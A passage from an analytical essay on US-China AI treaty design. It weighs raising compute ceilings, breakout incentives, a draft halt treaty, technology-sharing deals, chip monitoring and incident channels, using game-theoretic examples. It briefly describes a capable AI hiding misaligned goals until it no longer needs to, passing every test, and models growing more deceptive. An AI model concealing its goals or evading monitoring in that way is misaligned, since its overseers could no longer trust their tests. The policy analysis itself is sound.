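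### Who decides when to loosen?

To raise an AI ceiling safely, two governments have to agree that the next generation of models won't be dangerous. This is harder to settle than the size of a cartel's orders or a country's imports, which cartel members and customs officials can count, because the evidence about future models may support more than one answer.

In the scenario, such a dispute arises in 2031, when a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning while people use it. Chinese regulators think the method is safe, but American regulators want to ban it because a model could change after release in ways its earlier tests didn't cover. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other, and eventually both ban it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls this only half a deal and likens it to "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis", because the governments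 have no procedure for settling disagreements short of destroying each other's computers.

One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, and that even case-by-case bargaining would be better than the present situation. That may be true, but a government asked to sign the deal would also want to know how often it would lose when bargaining case by case.

One simple rule is to raise the ceiling only when both governments agree. Suppose each country's regulators wrongly approve one dangerous step in five and wrongly reject one safe step in five, and their errors are independent. Both would approve a dangerous step only 4 percent of the time, compared with a 36 percent chance that at least one would. But the rule would also block 36 percent of safe steps, and each blocked step would give a frustrated government another reason to leave. The regulators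 would also read the same research and might make the same mistakes, so the rule would protect them less than these figures suggest.

Either government could also misreport what it believes. Bagwell and Staiger (2004), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, studied trade agreements under which only a government itself knows how much political pressure it faces. If claiming to be under pressure brings relief, it has a reason to exaggerate. A shared AI ceiling weakens that motive, because a false claim loosens the rival's limit too. But a government whose companies have a stronger model ready to train would gain more from a higher ceiling, so it might play down the danger, while one whose companies were behind might exaggerate the danger to gain time.

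Plan A is meant to expose such claims through openness. The AI policy researcher Séb Krier complained that a small elite would decide which research to permit. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that anyone could check the regulators' evidence, since companies would have to publish their research. Outsiders could then spot a dishonest argument more easily, but they still couldn't settle a dispute between two honest governments that weighed the same risk differently.

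### Can the limits tighten again?

A cartel that cuts its price during a boom can raise it again the day after the boom ends. An AI ceiling is harder to lower again after it has been raised, because companies will have built products on the permitted models and researchers will know how to make them. In Plan A, the researchers will also have published their methods.

Small steps may be especially hard to reverse. The reader who proposed dismantling the chip industry imagined an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about a method for making its AI smoother to use. Some academics suspect that the model has also become more capable. By the time American regulators raise this with their Indian counterparts, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the method. Months later, tests suggest that it may make models more deceptive. A president with many other problems then has to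 persuade several countries to give up something they already use.

Plan A aims to make progress reversible, mainly through "mutually assured compute destruction". China builds its new data centres in Canada, where American forces could quickly seize them, and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, within easy reach of China. If the deal breaks down, both sets are destroyed, and the two countries return to roughly the computing power they had before.

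This matters because Plan A allows computing power to keep growing while restraining software. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson calculates that the world would have about 100 times as much computing power in 2033 as in 2030, and about 100 times that by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

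Davidson doubts that governments would carry out the threat. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would lose its own in return. To keep the United States from rebuilding quickly, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. It would also end up weaker relative to the United States. In the scenario, China has more than half as much computing power as the United States in 2040, but would have only a tenth as much if both sides lost everything built under the deal. A cartel's threat to cut prices is more credible because a firm can't do better than sell at cost once its rivals do.

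A government might also use this power for other reasons, such as gaining an advantage. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that China could gain one by starting a round of destruction if its economy depended less on AI chips. Radar can detect a rival's missile launch, but governments may have only a divided panel of experts to judge whether an intelligence explosion has begun.

According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, concluded that building more data centres makes sense only if secret projects are a serious concern and both inspection and destruction are reliable. Davidson would instead start by stopping the growth in chips and slowly permitting better software. He argues that governments could add chips later if that seemed safer, but would be very reluctant to destroy chips they already had. But better algorithms leak to secret projects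 more easily than chips do, and may produce AI whose reasoning people can't read.

### Do equal steps keep the balance?

The two firms in the cartel example are identical, so an equal price cut costs them the same, but an equal ceiling would affect the United States and China differently. Companies at the ceiling would have to wait while those below it caught up, so the leader would give up its lead. Alexander expects China to welcome the deal partly because it would replace a race China is losing with an enforced tie.

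*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that the terms that would attract China are the ones most likely to make the deal unacceptable in Washington. If the terms instead preserved a decisive American lead, China would see them as containment. Davidson, who is broadly sympathetic to Plan A, worries that if the deal collapsed in 2040 and nobody destroyed any data centres, China would be much better placed to win the race than it is today. Before the deal, the United States has 80 percent of the world's computing power and China has 8 percent. By 2040 their shares are 35 and 20 percent, and China has had access to all the published research.

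The balance could also shift while both countries obeyed the same ceiling. In Alexander's example, the American economy grows by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent. If they started at the same size, the American economy would be about nine times as large as China's after ten years, even though both countries used equally capable AI. Plan A would therefore limit growth too. AI-driven industry would stay in special zones that all sides could monitor, and tradable permits for computing power would hold each country to one doubling a year. Negotiators would then have to agree on industrial growth as well as AI, and each extra limit would be another that either side could cheat on.

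### How close is too close?

Loosening the terms can save an AI agreement while the permitted systems are still far from dangerous, but it can destroy the agreement later. Permitting more capable AI makes the agreement more valuable, because countries can use it for medicine and industry. It also brings every country closer to a decisive system, which leaves inspectors less time to catch one that breaks the agreement to build it.

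In the earlier breakout example, an open race is worth 4 and an unanswered success 28. Suppose that inspectors have a 10 percent chance each month of discovering a breakout, and that the other country can always respond if the breakout is discovered before it succeeds. At first the limits are so strict that the agreement is worth no more than a race. The two countries then raise the limits in steps.

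| Time from permitted AI to decisive AI | Value of the agreement | Highest chance of success that deters a breakout | Actual chance of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 4 | 0% | 2% | Fails |
| 24 months | 7 | 13% | 8% | Holds |
| 12 months | 10 | 25% | 28% | Fails |
| 6 months | 12 | 33% | 53% | Fails |

Loosening the terms by one step saves the agreement, but the next step undoes it. A cartel doesn't face this problem, because lowering its price in a boom costs its members some profit but never makes cheating easier.

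Plan A's long pause would come very late on this scale. At the scenario's default pace, AI goes from top human level to superintelligence in two months. With the inspectors in the example, a breakout from that level would succeed 81 percent of the time. To reduce that to 33 percent, the inspectors would need a 42 percent chance of detecting the breakout each month. If computing power had grown as planned by 2033, Davidson's 25-fold acceleration would shorten the two months to about two and a half days, and the inspectors would need a 36 percent chance each day. Inspectors stationed inside every declared data centre might achieve that. But Davidson thinks it would be very hard to make monitoring reliable against a government that could set millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses in it.

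A lower ceiling would give inspectors more time, but it wouldn't remove the temptation to cheat. One reader argued in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement that countries that thought AI very dangerous would agree to a lower ceiling and still cheat.

Negotiators also don't know where the danger begins. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that a capable AI with the wrong goals might hide them until it no longer needed to, so a step could look safe in every test and still be a disaster. In Plan A, safety during the long pause depends mainly on keeping the AI inside secure data centres, whatever its goals. A co-author said in the online discussion that if such methods stopped working at a lower level of ability, the pause would have to start there.

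Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects the plan to fail as written because people working with AI on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. But in remarks quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he sees some value in trying it, since the evidence it produced might lead world leaders to switch to a full halt. They would have to do so while their existing AI was making their countries richer every year.

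## What else could treaty design do?

Raising an AI ceiling step by step eventually makes a breakout easier, so negotiators have also looked for other treaty terms. These terms could stop development while a breakthrough is still far off, share the gains so that a country that falls behind loses less, expose a breach sooner, or clear up false alarms before anyone acts on them. Any of these might work while nobody is close to a decisive system, but it is harder to restrain a government whose researchers have just told it that they are nearly there.

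### Stopping well before the danger

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out a full draft treaty in which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt that could last for decades. The treaty's main limits are on the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model.

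| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve, and the developer may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

The upper limit is below the 3 × 10²⁴ operations that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using those models, but nobody could give them more than 10²³ operations of further training.

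Each country would have 120 days to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into sites open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to reach the reporting threshold and two years to reach the level that is banned.

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit models' capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. They also want development to stop before anyone builds a dangerous model. Once one exists, inspectors have to check what people run on their chips as well as what they train, and that is much harder.

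An early halt leaves both countries far from a decisive system, so a breakout takes longer and inspectors have more time to find it. In the earlier example of rising limits, though, the strictest version failed because it was worth no more to the countries than a race. The draft treaty would let countries keep running existing models and making chips, which gives them something to lose. Its supporters argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify what countries give up. But a government that saw much less danger would think it was giving up a great deal for little.

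Better algorithms could bring a breakthrough closer during the halt. In recent years, researchers have cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by about two thirds each year. If that continued for a little over four years, a training run too small to report could produce a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train. 16 H100s could finish that run in about a week. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer design cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress.

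Scher and colleagues would ban research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, into training spread over many small sites and into better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Governments would also offer asylum to whistleblowers.

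This might work against a large project, because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. But a few researchers with ordinary computers might be able to develop a different kind of AI unnoticed. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that governments could misuse the methods for checking compliance with such a ban, and that publishing those methods could help people evade them.

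The draft says it would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but that delay could weaken it. As of August 2025, it saw no clear sign that just running existing models could substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence. Jaffe and Sherburn's results are less reassuring, even though AI still struggles to invent new methods. If today's models can do useful AI research, the treaty would have to control how people use them.

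The draft is weakest when a country wants to leave. It requires a year's notice, and the departing country must hand over or disable its AI chips under supervision. A government that expected to have a decisive system within months would have little reason to comply. The United States or China could also block a special inspection of its own laboratories, because the treaty's council would begin with those two members and could order one only if both agreed.

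The other country would then have to rely on its own intelligence. The draft allows it to respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes. Scher and colleagues mention stronger barriers to withdrawal, such as switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's chips, but leave these out of the draft.

### Paying the laggard to hold back

A country that is behind might give up the race in return for something it would lose by rejoining. In a preliminary paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) modelled such a deal on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under that treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them, and in return they gain access to civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps them use the technology and checks that they keep their promise.

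In the model, two states can pay for AI research, which sometimes produces a discovery. Most discoveries bring ordinary economic benefits, but any discovery could turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race, benefits the winner and harms the loser. Research can also cause accidents that harm both states.

Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and it keeps that final discovery to itself. Only the laggard holds back, accepting that it will lose. If either side breaks the deal, they race.

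If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard far enough behind gives up even without a deal. If they are worth more and the stakes of the race are high, the deal may work only when the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, each state that does research has a 40 percent chance of a discovery in each period, and one discovery in ten is decisive. Winning brings a payoff of 1 per period and losing a payoff of -4.

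| Gap, in discoveries | Leader | Laggard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps the deal | Breaks it | Race |
| 2 | Keeps the deal | Keeps the deal | Deal holds |
| 3 or more | Breaks it | Keeps the deal | Race |

A laggard that is close behind would rather try to win than make a deal, and a leader that is far ahead doesn't fear the laggard enough to share anything. If the penalty for losing is only 1 per period, the leader won't share, no matter the size of its lead. Higher stakes can therefore make this kind of deal easier.

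However, the chance that any single discovery is decisive must be low. With the numbers above, the deal lasts 25 periods on average. If half of all discoveries were decisive, it would last only five, and the laggard would receive far less technology before it lost. The model keeps this chance constant, so it doesn't show what happens as a breakthrough approaches. A laggard that expected the chance to rise soon would have a reason to start racing beforehand.

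Paying the laggard money would be simpler than sharing technology, but it can fail where sharing works. While the leader pays, its research keeps widening the gap. Eventually the laggard is too far behind to threaten a race, and the leader can stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will rejoin the race while it still has a chance. Sharing technology avoids this problem by keeping the laggard close enough to rejoin later.

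A deal can hold even if neither side sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager found cases in which it holds even though the laggard could do research in secret, because the laggard would have to pay for that research and risk accidents while the decisive discovery was probably still a long way off. This deterrent weakens as a breakthrough approaches.

The history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers some support. Countries without nuclear weapons objected to the original American and Soviet draft, and in 1967 and 1968 the superpowers added guarantees of access to civilian technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Alliances also account for some of that restraint. Some studies found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, though one of these studies also found that countries that joined the treaty were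 less likely to start a weapons programme.

The nuclear powers already had the bomb when they made this offer. Under a similar AI deal, China would have to hold back while the United States finished developing the technology.

China might accept if it could count on a share of the final system. In the earlier trust dilemma, a state that could never catch up would tolerate at most a one-in-six chance that its rival would defect. If guaranteed access to the winner's AI raised the value of being left behind from −6 to 2, the state would tolerate up to a one-in-two chance. But a winner that nobody could challenge could break the promise. If it offered access over the internet without revealing how the system worked, it could end that access at any time.

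Aarne and Petrie discuss two guarantees that a leader could give before it wins. One would preserve the balance of power, but would require a large sacrifice from the leader. The other would let the leader continue if it proved it wasn't developing weapons that threatened other countries, such as a defence against their nuclear missiles. The leader would prefer the second, but inspectors would have to watch its whole research system for weapons nobody has yet imagined. By the time such a weapon appeared, the laggard might be too weak to object.

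A joint project would give both countries access from the start, and Scher and colleagues suggest that a globally monitored project could be one condition for ending the halt they propose. But a joint project would also make the partners nearly equal in knowledge, and in Gan's model, monitoring alone may not deter either of two equals from breaking away. The project would therefore have to keep its computing power where neither partner could seize it.

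### Catching a breach sooner

A defector gains less from a head start if its rival notices quickly. Aarne and Petrie propose putting a second processor beside each AI chip, inside a casing designed to resist tampering. This processor could give other countries reliable, almost immediate reports of what the chip was doing. It could also enforce agreed rules directly, for instance by blocking the training of any model above a certain size.

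Their model, which values mutual restraint at 1 and defeat or catastrophe at 0, can show how much the head start matters. If the two countries are level and the rival responds at once, the defector's chance of winning is about one half. A longer head start might raise it to 80 percent. With a 10 percent danger of catastrophe, defecting is worth:

| Value of winning | Rival responds at once | Defector gets a long head start |
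|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.68 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1.35 | 2.16 |

When winning is worth 1.5 or 2, the agreement holds only if defection is detected quickly. When winning is worth more than about 2.2, even immediate detection isn't enough. It removes the defector's head start, but both countries would still rather race from a level start than keep the agreement. If the danger of catastrophe were greater, at one in three, immediate detection would deter defection until winning was worth 3.

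Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on reporting breaches would probably be more stable than one that builds the limits into the chips. Under a reporting agreement, a country can drop its own restraint as soon as its rival breaks the deal. Built-in limits might seem safer because a government couldn't abandon them overnight, but this also means that a country that finds a way around them can build up a lead while its rival works out how to remove them from its own chips.

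Built-in limits would work better if a few hours of unrestricted computing could produce a decisive advantage, because any response would come too late. Aarne and Petrie didn't think this was plausible in 2025. It would become more plausible if computing power grew as much as Plan A allows, because an intelligence explosion could then be much faster.

Countries would also have to agree on how to change the rules. Chips could be designed to accept an update only if all the main parties had signed it, and to lock if the parties hadn't approved a new version within, say, a month. That would keep every chip up to date, but any party could then shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. To prevent this, the parties could let a majority extend the old rules, though some governments might worry about a majority combining against them. Alternatively, the chips could fall back on a basic set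 of rules that allowed only small computations, but this is technically difficult.

### What inspectors could use now

Treaty designers already have a common list of measures, though these may not be ready to use. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds that many of the same measures recur.

| Method | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence | Usable with little preparation, but of uncertain effectiveness |
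| Inspectors stationed at declared data centres | Possible now, but intrusive |
| Searches for undeclared data centres | Probably reliable for sites with 10,000 H100s, uncertain for 1,000 and difficult below 100 |
| Devices attached to existing chips to monitor data traffic or power use | Need more research and testing |
| Reporting features inside chips | Basic commercial versions exist, but a determined state could probably defeat them |
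| Chips that enforce treaty limits | Not yet secure enough for a treaty |

Baker and colleagues made their judgements about staff-based methods, attached devices and reporting features in July 2025, after interviewing 18 experts. The outlook had not changed much by the following spring. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that international proposals depend on mechanisms that "do not yet exist at governance grade", including meters inside chips and mathematical proof that a training run followed the rules.

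Scher and colleagues use an estimate of two to five years to develop chip controls that would withstand a capable state worried about getting caught. Less secure versions might take months. Installing the controls might then take countries another year or two, even if they already knew where their chips were. In the meantime, the draft treaty relies on inspectors and requires owners to switch off any chips that inspectors can't check.

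Several weak detection methods can be effective in combination. Suppose whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each have a 30 percent chance of exposing a breakout in time. If they work independently, there is a 66 percent chance that at least one succeeds. In the earlier breakout example, inspectors need to catch half of all attempts when an unanswered success is worth 16, so these three methods are enough. When success is worth 100, inspectors need to catch about 94 percent. Six independent methods could do that if each had a 40 percent chance of working, but not if each had a 30 percent chance.

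The three methods that depend on people may fail together, since a state that can keep its researchers silent weakens all three. Technical monitoring would provide a separate check, which matters most when the prize is largest. Gan found that cheaper monitoring also lets a pause last longer. Governments that want either benefit will have to fund research on monitoring before they are sure they will need it.

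### Clearing up false alarms

The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 could keep a false alarm from ending an agreement. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements by mid-November still didn't say who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert.

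The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has a more definite procedure. A country that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation isn't good enough, the complaining country can ask the council for a special inspection. Once the council approves one, inspectors must get access within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials may watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. The treaty would also prevent some alarms by requiring 14 days' notice before a country moves AI chips.

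Suppose a government initially thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its rival is cheating. Alarms go off in 80 percent of periods when the rival is cheating and 10 percent of periods when it isn't. An honest rival can explain an alarm convincingly 90 percent of the time, and a cheating one only 20 percent.

| What the government has seen | Chance that the rival is cheating |
|---|---|
| An alarm | 30% |
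| An alarm and a convincing explanation | 9% |
| An alarm and no convincing explanation | 77% |

A government close to a breakthrough would tolerate only a one-in-six chance that its rival was defecting, so it would break the agreement after the alarm alone but keep it after a convincing explanation. The explanation has to include evidence that is hard to fake. If a cheating rival could satisfy the government 80 percent of the time, a convincing explanation would lower the government's estimate of the chance of defection only from 30 to 27 percent. A telephone line would then do little good without inspectors to check what the other side said.

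Waiting for an explanation also gives a cheat more time. It adds at least six days, five for the explanation and one for access, plus however long the council takes to decide. Six days is a small part of a one-year response window, but about a tenth of the two months in which AI could go from top human level to superintelligence at Plan A's default pace. Scher and colleagues chose five days rather than the ten that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows because AI advances quickly, and they think even five may be too long. A government could prepare to restart its own research while it waited, if both sides had agreed in advance that such preparations weren't a breach.

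### Reviewing the limits before an advance

Some changes are predictable enough to discuss beforehand. The railroads out of Chicago lowered their rates calmly when they knew the lakes were about to reopen, while surprises set off price wars. Two governments could hold a review before a new generation of chips arrives or a large data centre opens, and decide what limits would apply.

The draft treaty requires a review conference every three years. If its ban on research failed and algorithms kept improving at the recent rate, the computing power needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of 27 between conferences. The draft therefore gives the head of its technical body emergency powers to change the training thresholds, the size of chip clusters that countries must declare, and the boundaries of banned research. These changes last 30 days, after which both the United States and China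 must approve them. The technical body would also test models that developers had trained under the limits, to see whether the limits still work.

A fixed review date could become the known last round of the game. If both governments expect the next conference to fail, each has a reason to start preparing for a race beforehand. It therefore matters which rules apply if they can't agree. The draft treaty has no end date, and its existing limits stay in force unless both the United States and China agree to weaken them. Neither can end restraint by refusing to renew it, although either can still withdraw. Surprise discoveries remain a problem, because no review can be scheduled for an advance that nobody expects.

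### How the terms compare

| Term | What it changes | What it needs beforehand | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early halt with a research ban | Keeps a decisive system far away | An inventory of chips and controls on research | Better algorithms bring the system within reach |
| Technology for restraint | Gives the laggard more to lose by racing | A suitable gap and a low chance that any one discovery is decisive | The laggard gets too close, or the leader no longer needs it |
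| Shared access or a joint project | Makes losing less costly | Control that the winner can't take back | One partner takes over or breaks away |
| Near-real-time monitoring | Shortens a defector's head start | Trusted devices or permanent inspectors, and a rival ready to respond | The prize is so large that both sides prefer a race |
| Limits built into chips | Makes a sudden breach harder | Secure chips and agreed ways to update their rules | One side escapes the limits while the other remains bound |
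| Incident procedures | Reduces defection caused by mistakes | Staff, deadlines and access to evidence | A cheat's explanation is convincing, or the delay is too long |
| Scheduled reviews | Reduces surprise | Shared forecasts and limits that continue by default | An advance arrives between reviews, or both sides expect the talks to fail |

Some of these terms conflict. Technology sharing could spread research that an early halt forbids. Under incident procedures, a government is supposed to wait for an explanation, but deterrence depends on a quick response. Built-in limits make a sudden breach harder, but they also slow a country's response if its rival has evaded the limits.

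These measures also take different amounts of time to prepare. If the United States and China signed a treaty a year before they expected a breakthrough, they could exchange inspectors, protect whistleblowers and staff an incident channel in time. But chips that could reliably enforce the limits would not be ready if they take two to five years to develop, as estimated.
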